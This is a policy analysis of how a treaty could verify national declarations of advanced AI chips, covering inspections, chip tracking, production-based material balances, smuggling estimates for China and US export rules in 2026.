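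*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* acknowledges that remote checks reveal little about chips in transit or in warehouses, because chips that are switched off don't respond. A visiting inspector can see those chips, establish which building they are in, and test them with the network unplugged. The study also suggests asking owners to return randomly chosen chips at short notice. It rates this as highly effective, though export officials don't do it yet. Inspectors under an AI agreement could examine the returned chips in a laboratory for altered parts.

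Scher and Thiergart describe a device that both sides could trust more. It seals a secure processor and the AI chip in one enclosure, and opening the enclosure would destroy the chip. They estimate one to two years to develop the device and another year to manufacture it and fit it to existing chips. The MIRI draft sets a 120-day deadline for the first register, so the first count would have to rely on human inspectors. Baker and colleagues also expect states to be able to get around security features built into chips until researchers make substantial progress.

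### Chip tracking in 2026

The chip-tracking systems that companies and lawmakers were working on in 2026 were meant to stop smuggling, not to support a treaty. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI computing) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that customers can use it to prove the identity and location of their chips in US government audits. Fleet Intelligence then covered more than 100,000 chips, equivalent to about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide.

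Before that, Nvidia had reportedly required the location-tracking software only of Southeast Asian companies that wanted official partner status. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* noted that the software was otherwise voluntary and that Nvidia did not automatically receive every user's location data. The customer installs the software, which can read information from the chips but cannot change how they run.

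The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defense bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

Accounts differ on whether chip makers can do this. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives told him they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to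 requests for comment.

The law might not lead to much remote tracking, since the drafts also let the Commerce Department choose inspections instead. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the March version called for "periodic" audits without saying that they must be random or at short notice. Rehman has no legal training, but the point is a good one, because an owner who knows the date can hide any discrepancies first. That version also gave the department up to a year to impose the requirement.

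Even if Congress passes the bill, it will cover only exports. It won't produce a list of the chips in American data centers or of those that Chinese companies make for use in China, and these would be much of what the two countries had to declare.

### What inspections would cost

In 2023, Baker compared the likely workload of inspecting data centers with that of the IAEA, which was carrying out about 2,900 inspections a year. Estimates at the time put the number of large data centers at 100 to 1,000, and not all of those had advanced AI chips. That many inspections would have allowed at least two visits a year to each data center.

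He also estimated how many chips inspectors would have to examine each year to have a 90% chance of catching a violation that needed 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year. He deliberately assumed a total of 2.5 billion chips, far more than existed, and got a range of 58,000 to 580,000. For comparison, by his rough count, IAEA inspectors examined about 140,000 items a year, plus 25,000 seals.

Baker deliberately used a chip count that was far too high. With today's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, his formula gives only 460 to 4,650 checks a year for the same violations. But to catch a violation involving 130 chips, inspectors would need about 360,000 checks, more than twice the IAEA's total.

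The number of sites is a bigger problem. By the estimates that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, visiting each of the 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts once a year would take fewer inspections than the IAEA carries out. But visiting each of the 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts once, even just to rule out those without AI chips, would take three to ten times as many inspections as the IAEA carries out in a year. Baker's standard for comparing such numbers is generous, since it counts anything less than ten times larger as "roughly similar".

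Inspections also interrupt work. Baker assumes that each check puts 100 chips out of use for a day. A site with 100,000 chips would then lose about a third of a day's output to 299 checks, and about three days' output to 2,950 checks. He assumes that nuclear plants lose about two days a year to IAEA inspections, so the loss from even the larger sample is not far above that. However, a single stopped server can hold up a training run on thousands of chips, so operators would want inspectors to come during planned maintenance, which conflicts with surprise visits.

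Finding enough inspectors may be harder than paying for them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* reports that the American export control agency already struggles with a small budget and outdated technology. The paper recommends accredited private auditors, but no accreditation system exists yet, and a rival government would be unlikely to accept an auditor hired by the company being inspected.

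### Keeping the operator's secrets

Operators will object to foreign inspectors walking among machines that hold their model weights and customers' data. An inspector could steal something, plant a listening device, or learn from the wiring how a company trains its models. Baker expects AI chip users to worry about spies and saboteurs, but notes that states have accepted nuclear inspectors close to sensitive equipment.

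One answer is managed access, which the Chemical Weapons Convention allows during challenge inspections. The host can cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to a selection of rooms that they choose, but it has to make every reasonable effort to satisfy their concerns in other ways. At a data center, the operator could cover screens and network labels, stop the job on a selected server and wipe its memory before the test. Because covers can also hide chips, inspectors would have to insist on seeing the front of every server.

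The two sides must also agree on equipment. An operator won't want to plug in an inspector's laptop, which might copy data, and the inspector can't rely on the operator's, which might show false results. They could jointly buy several identical devices and choose at random which ones to use and which ones each side may take apart. Baker and colleagues propose mutually vetted devices for the harder job of checking what chips are used for, along with small clusters that both sides guard and use to analyse the results. Many of these technologies do not exist yet.

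To test a register entry, a device needs to report only whether a chip is a working H100 and whether its number is in the register. It doesn't need to read any weights or code, so a first count should be much less intrusive than checking how an operator trains its models.

The connections between chips are harder to check discreetly. Inspectors need to know whether Port Ellery's 4,096 chips form one cluster or eight, but the operator may want to hide the network layout. Inspectors could send test signals between randomly chosen pairs of servers and record only whether each signal arrived and how quickly. The operator would have to leave the network running as normal during the test, because switching off a few links could make one cluster look like eight.

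## Comparing the declarations with the number of chips made

To estimate how many chips a register leaves out, the parties need a count that doesn't come from the chips' owners. The few companies that make advanced chips and their parts can supply one. The parties would then compare the number of chips that should exist with the number states declare, as in a nuclear material balance.

### What a country should have

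For chips, the number that a country should have on the reference date is

$$E = P + I - X - D - F.$$

Here $P$ is the number of chips the country's factories have made since a chosen start year, $I$ is its imports and $X$ is its exports. $D$ is the number certified as destroyed, and $F$ is the number that failed and were scrapped without a certificate. The unaccounted-for residual is $E$ minus the number the country declares. For the world as a whole, imports and exports cancel.

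Suppose a country has made 200,000 chips since 2022, imported 1.5 million and exported 100,000. Its companies have certificates for 20,000 destroyed chips and report that another 20,000 broke and were thrown away. The country should have 1.56 million chips left. If it declares 1.5 million, 60,000 are unaccounted for. They could be in a hidden data center or a landfill, or they may never have existed because someone overestimated the imports.

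The parties would have to agree on what counts as one chip. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold 6 million GPUs of its Blackwell generation. As Epoch AI explains, he was counting the two pieces of silicon in each package separately, so customers had received 3 million chips in the usual sense. If a state declared packages and the treaty body counted pieces of silicon, the state would seem to be hiding half its chips.

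Sales have grown so fast that the choice of start year makes a limited difference to the total. Epoch AI's Nvidia count starts in 2022, and about half the capacity counted since then was added in 2025. But Nvidia's A100 went on sale in 2020, so a balance that starts in 2022 leaves out those sold earlier. A state that still had them would declare more A100s than the balance accounts for. If the parties compared only totals, that surplus could offset newer chips that the state had hidden, so they should balance each chip model separately.

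### Where to count

An AI chip begins as a die, a piece of silicon that the manufacturer cuts from a wafer. A packaging plant mounts the die next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and a server maker then installs the finished chip. Inspectors could count the dies or chips at each stage.

Wafer counts are the hardest to use. TSMC publishes its revenue for each generation of its manufacturing process, and Epoch AI divides this by an estimated price per wafer. For the most advanced process in 2025, Epoch's quarterly counts were 4 to 13% higher than those of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. By Epoch's figures, TSMC made about 3.4 million advanced wafers in 2025. Most advanced wafers become parts for phones, computers and network equipment. The four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used only about 11% of world capacity in 2024 and 2025, according to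 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Each wafer yields dozens of AI dies, and at 30 per wafer, a 1% error in the estimate of TSMC's 2025 output amounts to about a million dies.

High-bandwidth memory goes almost entirely into AI chips, so a count of it is easier to interpret. Epoch AI subtracts the memory that the four designers used from the estimated world supply. In the last quarter of 2024, about 38% was left over, which fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling before new American export controls. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to China that December. At eight stacks per chip, that is enough for 875,000 chips, but the buyers could keep the memory for years before using it. A memory count therefore gives an upper limit on how many chips a country could have made, and may well overstate how many it has.

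Packaging is probably the best single stage at which to count chips. Virtually all high-end AI chips go through a TSMC process called CoWoS, and few other products do. The four designers took 80 to 85% of CoWoS capacity by one Epoch AI estimate and over 90% in 2025 by another. TSMC knows how much its plants actually packaged, while outsiders have only rough estimates of their capacity, which analysts put at 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025.

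Sales records are the most detailed source, because chips have model names and serial numbers by the time they are sold. But these records leave out unsold stock. Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and reportedly had about 700,000 H200s waiting for permission to go to China. A sales count would miss these chips, although nobody was hiding them and the MIRI draft would require states to declare them.

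The stages also happen at different times. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes a wafer about ten weeks before the chip is sold and that packaging begins about eight weeks before the sale. Counts for the same reference date will therefore differ unless each one accounts for partly built chips.

Several counts are better than one because their errors have different causes. If a factory gets more good dies from each wafer than analysts think, the chip count based on wafers will be too low, but the count based on memory won't change. Several counts also help show where chips went missing. Suppose the estimates from wafers and memory are both a million chips of some model, the packaging plant shipped 990,000, and server makers received 940,000. Investigators would begin with whoever handled the chips between the packaging plant and the server makers, because 50,000 went missing there. To conceal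 that loss, someone would need false records from companies in several countries.

Published estimates are not independent in this way. Epoch AI estimates chip sales, then calculates from those estimates how much memory and packaging the designers used. If the sales estimates are wrong, the memory and packaging figures will be wrong too.

### How many chips there are, and who has them

The AI chips that the main designers sold up to the end of 2025 had a combined capacity of about 20.2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the 4.5 million that Epoch had not traced to a named company. They expect that much of this capacity could be traced too, and they treat the remainder, on the order of a million H100-equivalents, as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

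They call these units chips, but the figures are almost certainly H100-equivalents. The total matches Epoch's total in that unit, and the 1.12 million attributed to China is close to the sum of Epoch's estimates of 710,000 H100-equivalents from Huawei and 400,000 from Nvidia's official sales. The number of physical chips can be different. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI computing, had about 520,000 chips at the end of 2025, with the capacity of 852,000 H100s. A million missing H100-equivalents could be as few as 400,000 Blackwell chips.

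The last step, from 4.5 million to about a million, is a judgement for which Koopmanschap and Barten give no calculation. Some of the remainder has known owners, such as Tesla, which has reported 120,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI thinks much of the rest may belong to the dozens of small cloud companies, but knows of no full breakdown. The remainder presumably also includes most of the chips smuggled into China, which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts at 660,000 H100-equivalents.

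No one has followed the other 15.7 million chips from the factory to their owners either. For Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI starts from the company's statements that its largest customers account for about half of its data-center revenue. It divides that half among them, mainly using analysts' estimates, and converts the revenue into a number of chips. This is a sensible way to estimate what Microsoft owns, but it can't put a firm limit on the number of hidden chips, because if the estimate of total production is too low, some chips will be in neither the 15.7 million nor the 4.5 million.

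Ownership of AI chips is concentrated. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, and five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) together had over 70%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Another Epoch AI summary puts the five companies' share at about two-thirds. Honest declarations from these companies would therefore cover most of the world total. Declarations from AI developers would cover much less. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five leading developers used a combined 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all of theirs.

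### How much a counting error could hide

A 5% error in a total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents is about a million, enough for ten clusters of 100,000. Current estimates are less precise than that. Most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two. Some of this uncertainty comes from the chip prices Epoch has to assume. It attributes about $126 billion of Nvidia's revenue to the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. At $30,000 a chip, Nvidia would have sold 4.2 million Hopper chips, and at $25,000 it would have sold 5 million.

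Nvidia and Amazon have published figures that can be used to check these estimates. Epoch AI counted 2.54 million Blackwell chips through October 2025, while the figure from Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, comes to 3 million. Epoch AI first estimated 2.5 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, and Amazon then disclosed 1.4 million. In H100-equivalents, the Blackwell estimate was roughly 1.1 million too low and the Trainium2 estimate about 700,000 too high. Each error is similar in size to the total that Koopmanschap and Barten leave unaccounted for.

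How precise would a balance have to be? Let $\sigma$ be the standard error of the residual. If the parties want false alarms no more than 5% of the time, they should ignore any residual below about $1.64\,\sigma$. To have a 95% chance of exceeding that level, a hidden stock must be at least

$$1.64\,\sigma + 1.64\,\sigma \approx 3.3\,\sigma.$$

With a standard error of 1% of the world total, or about 200,000 H100-equivalents, the balance would reliably reveal a hidden stock of 660,000. Revealing a stock of 100,000 would require a standard error of about 0.15%. The balance could not reliably reveal the 130 H100s that could break the MIRI limit in 90 days, because that would require a standard error of about 40 chips.

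A treaty body with access to company records could estimate chip production much more accurately than outside analysts, because Nvidia knows its own prices and TSMC knows how many wafers it has shipped. A national balance also has a smaller total than a global one, so the same percentage error amounts to fewer chips. For a country with 2 million H100-equivalents, a standard error of 1% would be enough to reveal a discrepancy of about 66,000. But a national balance depends on trade records, which are often worse than factory records.

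Chips could be hidden even if the residual were zero. With a standard error of 200,000, up to about 330,000 H100-equivalents could be missing without the balance being good evidence of it. Errors can also cancel out, for example if a state hides 50,000 chips and overstates the number it scrapped by 50,000. Gaps in the production count can also conceal missing chips. Epoch AI leaves out chips designed by Meta, Microsoft, Intel and several start-ups, which it thinks amount to less than 10% of world capacity. If owners declared a million H100-equivalents of these chips and the parties compared all declarations with Epoch's total, a million H100-equivalents of the chips Epoch does count could be missing and the totals would still match.

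A positive residual, however, may have an innocent cause. Epoch AI warns that the unattributed part of its memory and packaging figures may include other designers' chips, idle capacity, partners' inventories and errors in its model. It trusts its annual figures more than its quarterly ones, which depend heavily on when each part was used. Under the MIRI draft, states would update their registers every 90 days, but the parties should probably wait for a full year's balance before accusing anyone over a modest residual. They could use the quarterly figures to decide which records to request.

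### Broken and retired chips

Nobody has published good figures on how many AI chips fail or go out of service. Epoch AI thinks chips typically last between three and six years, but it calls the exact figures controversial and doesn't subtract retirements from its totals. For CoreWeave, it had to assume that the company retired about half of its 17,000 older GPUs during 2023 and none of its 2023 purchases in 2024. Both assumptions are plausible, but they show how much freedom an analyst has, and a state could use the same freedom to explain away missing chips.

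For a study of world capacity this hardly matters, because recent chips outnumber old ones. It matters a lot for a residual. Suppose that of the 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, half were six months old on average and the other half two years old. Each percentage point of annual failure would then have removed about

$$0.01 \times (10 \times 0.5 + 10 \times 2) \text{ million} = 250{,}000.$$

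If owners claimed that 5% of their chips failed each year when the true rate was 3%, they would be reporting half a million working H100-equivalents as failed.

Retired chips may still work. A cloud company may replace its A100s because newer chips earn more per unit of electricity, then sell the old ones to someone who will run them for years. Retired chips should therefore stay in the balance until they are destroyed, as should broken chips that a technician could repair.

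Once the MIRI draft's rule on broken chips takes effect, nobody has to estimate failures anymore. Only losses that inspectors have certified count, so $F$ in the formula stops growing and every later loss goes into $D$. Operators have to store broken chips until an inspector comes, which is a minor inconvenience. The inspectors would have to test or identify each chip before crushing it, since an owner could hand over a replica and keep the real one.

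For chips scrapped earlier, the parties could accept losses documented at the time, such as by a warranty claim or a recycler's receipt. For undocumented losses, they could set a maximum rate for each chip model, based on the maintenance logs of large operators. If the annual failure rate in those logs was around 3%, a ministry that claimed 15% for its own clusters would have to produce evidence. Some honest owners would exceed the limit, particularly small ones that had bad luck and kept no records, so it would be better to treat an excess as a reason to ask questions than as proof of concealment.

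### The American and Chinese balances

For the United States, it is easier to establish how many chips were made than how many are now in the country. TSMC's work for American chip designers leaves wafer orders, packaging records, invoices and audited accounts. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips, not where they are, and the big American companies often build data centers abroad, so Google's 5 million H100-equivalents can't all be assumed to be in the United States. To locate the chips, the US government would need import and export records, or the companies' own lists of sites.

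The number of AI chips made in China is uncertain. On paper, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new AI computing power there, but it doesn't publish chip counts. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, the investment firm Bernstein estimated 700,000, and the US Commerce Department gave a figure of 200,000. Epoch AI suggests that the department may have counted only chips made entirely in China, which would leave out those with TSMC dies or imported memory, both of which Huawei used until recently. Epoch's estimate is about 800,000 chips, or 530,000 H100-equivalents. Foreign suppliers' records could confirm part of Huawei's past output, but they will cover less of its production as Chinese factories replace those suppliers.

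Some Chinese manufacturers' chips are easier to count. Cambricon, a much smaller company listed in Shanghai, said in its annual report that it made 127,673 chips of all kinds in 2025 and sold 117,436 of them. Excluding small chips for other devices, Epoch AI estimates that it sold about 110,000 AI chips, equivalent to about 29,000 H100s.

Estimates of China's total stock differ widely, partly because they measure different things. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (2026) estimates the stock from demand and compares the result with a colleague's supply-side estimate.

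| Estimate | H100-equivalents | What it covers or assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | 1.1 million | Official Nvidia sales and Huawei's output |
| The same plus smuggled chips | 1.8 million (1.4 to 2.7 million) | The range reflects only the uncertainty about smuggling |
| ChinaTalk, from supply | 2.7 million | Includes smuggled chips and estimated access to Western cloud computing |
| ChinaTalk, from demand | 2.8 million (1.9 to 5.6 million) | 10 to 30% of all chips are active at any moment |
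| Chinese ministry's 1,882 exaflops | 0.95 to 3.8 million | Depends on the unstated number format |

The 2.7 million is not directly comparable with a national declaration, since chips that Chinese companies rent abroad would appear in another state's register.

The demand-side estimate begins with the work that Chinese AI systems do. ChinaTalk adds up chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses, and concludes that running them takes 237,000 H100-equivalents at any given moment. It assumes that 55% of the chips installed for this purpose are busy. For training it starts from the computing that the Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed for one model, raises the figure by half because it suspects underreporting, and scales up to all Chinese developers. That gives 128,000 more. Finally, it assumes that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are active, as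 the rest are in transit, awaiting installation or in reserve:

$$\frac{237{,}000 / 0.55 + 128{,}000}{0.20} \approx 2.8 \text{ million}.$$

The second division appears to count some idle time twice. The 20% is meant to be the share of all chips running at a given moment, but the roughly 558,000 chips in the numerator include some that are waiting for a request or for the next training run. By ChinaTalk's figures, only about 271,000 are running at a typical moment (237,000 for users and, averaged over the year, 34,000 for training). Dividing that by 20% gives 1.4 million, with a range of 0.9 to 2.7 million. The close match with the supply-side figure is therefore not very reassuring, and ChinaTalk acknowledges that both estimates could be wrong and agree by chance.

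Demand is also a poor guide to the chips inspectors would most want to find. ChinaTalk's least certain figure is the 45,000 H100-equivalents it estimates for government surveillance, military and industrial uses, and there is almost no public information about military AI. Chips in storage do no work, so the estimate counts them only through the assumed 20%.

If Beijing declared either 1.5 million or 2.5 million H100-equivalents, public estimates couldn't show that it was wrong. A declaration would be easier to test if it also gave each manufacturer's output by model and year, and the number of wafers and memory stacks used. Other governments could then check the figures for imported parts against their own companies' shipping records. Inspectors would need access to the factories in China to check the figures for parts made there.

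## Tracing chips that were resold, rented out or smuggled

A national balance depends on import and export figures, which are least reliable for chips that have changed hands several times. In an invented example, 50 servers, each with eight Nvidia H200s, left the factory in early 2025. The server maker sold them to a distributor in Singapore, which sold them to Lanmere Cloud, a Malaysian company that rents out computing. A year later Lanmere sold them to a reseller, Quill Trading, which passed them on to whoever runs them now.

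| Sale | What the papers show | Who could supply the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Maker to distributor | 50 server numbers, 400 chip numbers, price and date | Nothing is missing |
| Distributor to Lanmere | Server numbers, customs entry, delivery address | The maker, which knows the chips in each server |
| Lanmere to Quill | An invoice for "used servers, 50 units" | Lanmere, from its equipment records |
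| Quill to the final site | Perhaps a freight bill | Quill, the freight company or the new owner |

The maker's records trace the chips only as far as Lanmere, and Lanmere's trace them only as far as Quill. Customer checks don't help much here, because they screen a buyer before export and, as *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* acknowledges, can't monitor it afterwards. Investigators can also work backwards, but only after someone has found the chips. If an inspector reads a chip's serial number at the final site, the maker can look up the distributor, the distributor can name Lanmere, and Lanmere then has to say who bought the servers.

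American investigators have tried to trace chips forward from sales records in the case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. According to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), the Commerce Department opened the case in 2024 and in May 2025 asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. A month later, American agents and Singaporean police visited the company and interviewed its chief executive. The case was still open in November 2026, when a joint statement by the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026) announced no charges against Megaspeed. The company denies wrongdoing, according to Business Standard's *Explained*.

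### Resale, rental, diversion and dismantling

If Quill sold the servers to a Japanese university, probably nobody broke a rule, but a clerical error might lead both Malaysia and Japan to list the servers, or neither to. Once an agreement is in force, the MIRI draft's transfer notices would prevent most such mistakes. For earlier sales, a government could require each company to account for every AI chip it has bought, by showing the chip or naming the buyer it was sold to.

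If Lanmere had kept the servers and rented them to a Chinese company, no chip would have moved and Malaysia's entry would have stayed the same. Such rentals became a large business. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best American chips could apparently rent them abroad, and that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers.

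Chips diverted in breach of export controls often have plenty of paperwork, but it is false. cash.ch's *USA genehmigen Chip-Export nach China und gehen gegen Schmuggler vor* describes a network that, according to American investigators, bought H100s and H200s through straw buyers and middlemen and then misdeclared them. Lanmere could similarly have given its own address as the destination and sent the servers straight to Shenzhen, and the first two rows of the table would look the same.

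Technicians can also take chips out of servers and sell them separately. Lanmere's racks would still hold 50 servers with the right numbers on the outside, so anyone who counted only servers would find nothing wrong. The cases that Epoch AI collected include a college student with six A100s and a Shenzhen merchant with 60. Loose chips are hard to track under the MIRI draft, because a buyer with 16 H100-equivalents or fewer has nothing to declare. If the register listed each chip's number as well as each server's, inspectors could at least recognise the chips when someone later assembled them into a larger set.

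### How many chips smugglers have taken to China

Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents begins with a list of public allegations from 2024 and 2025. These allegations add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, equal to roughly a quarter of the computing power that China is thought to have imported legally or made itself.

Two cases account for almost 90% of that. Prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, which Epoch converts to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. Megaspeed accounts for another 111,000, a figure based on a small material balance. Journalists found that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 chips could be in China, in a warehouse or with a lawful buyer.

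Epoch says its total could be too high because courts have not tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. The Supermicro indictment, for example, explicitly places only $510 million worth of servers in China, although other passages suggest that most of the servers got there. The total could also be too low because it includes only cases that reporters or prosecutors have made public. Epoch thinks this second problem is almost certainly larger.

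To correct for both, Epoch in effect calculates

$$\text{smuggled chips} \approx \frac{\text{alleged chips} \times \text{share that really reached China}}{\text{share of smuggling that comes to light}}.$$

If three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all the others reached China, the total is about 150,000 after subtracting a fifth for inaccurate reporting. If a quarter of smuggling is detected, which is Epoch's middle assumption, the true total is about 600,000. It is 190,000 if 80% is detected, and 1.5 million if only 10% is. Epoch's simulation, which draws each input at random many times, gives a median of 530,000 and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, for which there is little evidence. Epoch based it partly on how much tax evasion and corporate fraud the authorities detect.

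A second simulation starts from the Chinese grey market. For 2024, it multiplies 38 to 150 sellers by 204 to 12,000 chips each, then adds an allowance for buyers who don't use a middleman. Together with a similar calculation for 2025, this gives a median of 700,000. Epoch averages the two simulations to get its final range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Averaging narrows the range, which is justified only if the errors in the two simulations are mostly independent, and Epoch says that some of the same chips probably appear in both.

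Scher and colleagues at MIRI had earlier estimated 100,000 to 1 million. Epoch's range overlaps most of that range but is higher at both ends. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, and a ChinaTalk analyst estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 combined. The rough agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk built on the think tank's figure and Epoch borrowed much of its market model.

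Court findings have added little so far. The firmest number on Epoch's list, 1,776 H100s, is supported by a plea deal but makes up less than 1% of the total. Legal 500 reports that by November 2026 prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations with smuggling chips worth billions of dollars, but charges alone don't establish that the smuggling took place.

### American rules in late 2026

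In January 2026 it became easier to sell chips to China lawfully. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of export licences for chips up to the level of the H200. The Federal Register text limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half of what American customers receive, and requires buyers to screen remote users. Mondaq (2026) adds that a laboratory in the United States must test the chips and that a 25% tariff applies. A smuggled H200 from 2025 may therefore sit beside an identical one imported under licence in 2026.

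The rules for Chinese companies outside China stayed unclear for longer. In May 2025 the US government announced that it would not enforce a Biden-era rule on worldwide chip sales. The bureau did not state until 31 May 2026 that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence wherever it is located, according to Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026). It is unclear how many chips such companies received in the intervening year. The guidance didn't require data centers to stop using those chips, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

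Rental came under control on 19 November, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. It requires a licence for chips going to any data center in the world that provides a significant volume of computing to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This unit multiplies speed by bit length, as the MIRI draft does, so the threshold equals

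$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}840} \approx 758 \text{ H100s}.$$

Linked data centers count as one. Data centers that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Lanmere's 400 H200s would be below the threshold. But the rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil unless the recipient has an American parent, so Lanmere would need a licence to buy more.

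The bureau also reinterpreted an older rule. Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips meant "for an entity" headquartered in China. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the bureau now says the rule always covered data centers where a Chinese company used more than half the computing, and it tells violators to report themselves. The owner of a Malaysian data center who followed a lawyer's advice in 2024 may have chips that the bureau considers unlawfully exported.

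Enforcement has been less steady than rule-making. On 5 November President Trump authorised, for the third time that year, a crackdown on companies suspected of diverting chips to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had repeatedly stalled the crackdown, according to an Axios report relayed in The Business Times' *Lutnick stalled Trump crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China* (2026). According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the remote-access rule, although the bureau is part of Lutnick's department.

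Later in November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six affiliates on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. A former White House official argued that the listing would have almost no effect because it lacked a designation that would extend it to foreign-made chips. Tom's Hardware disagrees in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, because another rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made. The Chip Security Act was still not law in early December.

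### Declaring chips that should not be there

Suppose China joined an agreement and had to submit a register. If it listed smuggled chips with their serial numbers, Nvidia could look up who first bought each one, and American prosecutors could start with that buyer. Epoch notes that selling these chips is not illegal within China, so their Chinese owners have less to fear at home, but they could lose their suppliers and end up on the Entity List. If China left the chips out, its baseline would be false from the start. By Epoch's figures for the end of 2025, it would omit between a fifth and three-fifths of the country's computing capacity.

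An amnesty would remove the owners' main reason for not declaring their chips. The United States would promise not to punish anyone over chips registered by a deadline. The promise would have to cover sellers and shippers as well as owners, since investigators can use serial numbers to trace all of them. A narrower version would bar prosecutors only from using the register as evidence, so cases like Supermicro's could continue on other evidence. The United States would find that easier to accept, but smugglers would have to trust prosecutors not to use the register to decide whom to investigate.

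An amnesty can reward smuggling, because a company that bought smuggled chips keeps them while a competitor that obeyed the law has none. Other buyers may also start to count on a second amnesty. Setting the cut-off date in the past partly solves this, because nobody can profit by rushing in more chips after the announcement. Declared chips also come under monitoring and the training cap, which reduces the owner's gain. Without an amnesty, the chips would stay where they are, out of inspectors' sight, making it harder for a government to limit what people train on them.

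That reply is fairly convincing on security but much less so on fairness. Negotiators could make the terms fairer by subtracting some or all of the declared smuggled chips from the number China may import under licence. If China declared 600,000 smuggled H100-equivalents and lost 300,000 from its future quota, its companies would keep only half the benefit. But the larger the deduction, the more China gains by declaring fewer chips.

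States could instead declare chips without saying where they came from. The register would list how many chips of each model are at each site, and inspectors would attach their own numbered tags on the first visit. Prosecutors would learn little about the suppliers, but nobody could tell whether another state had listed the same chips. The treaty body could solve this by comparing the makers' serial numbers, if both governments trusted it to keep them secret. Hashing the numbers would not protect them by itself, because Nvidia has a list of every number it has issued and could hash them all and look for matches.

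Scher and colleagues suggest buy-backs for reluctant owners in general, but buying back smuggled chips would be expensive. The Supermicro servers cost about $18,000 per H100-equivalent, so 660,000 H100-equivalents would have cost about $12 billion new. Epoch says resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times as high, which could bring the total to $18–24 billion. It's hard to imagine Congress paying that to companies that evaded American law. The Chinese government could pay instead, which would help persuade private owners but wouldn't address the government's own reasons to keep chips off the list.

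Makers could penalize owners who don't declare their chips by refusing repairs, spare parts and software updates for any chip that isn't in a register. But owners of smuggled chips probably can't count on official support anyway, and a chip still works with year-old software. Switching off undeclared chips remotely would be far more effective, but makers have to build in that function beforehand. Sharma (2026), in *'Kill switch'*, knows of no widely documented case in which a maker has admitted remotely disabling chips over an export violation. China would also be unlikely to accept a treaty that let an American company turn off its data centers.

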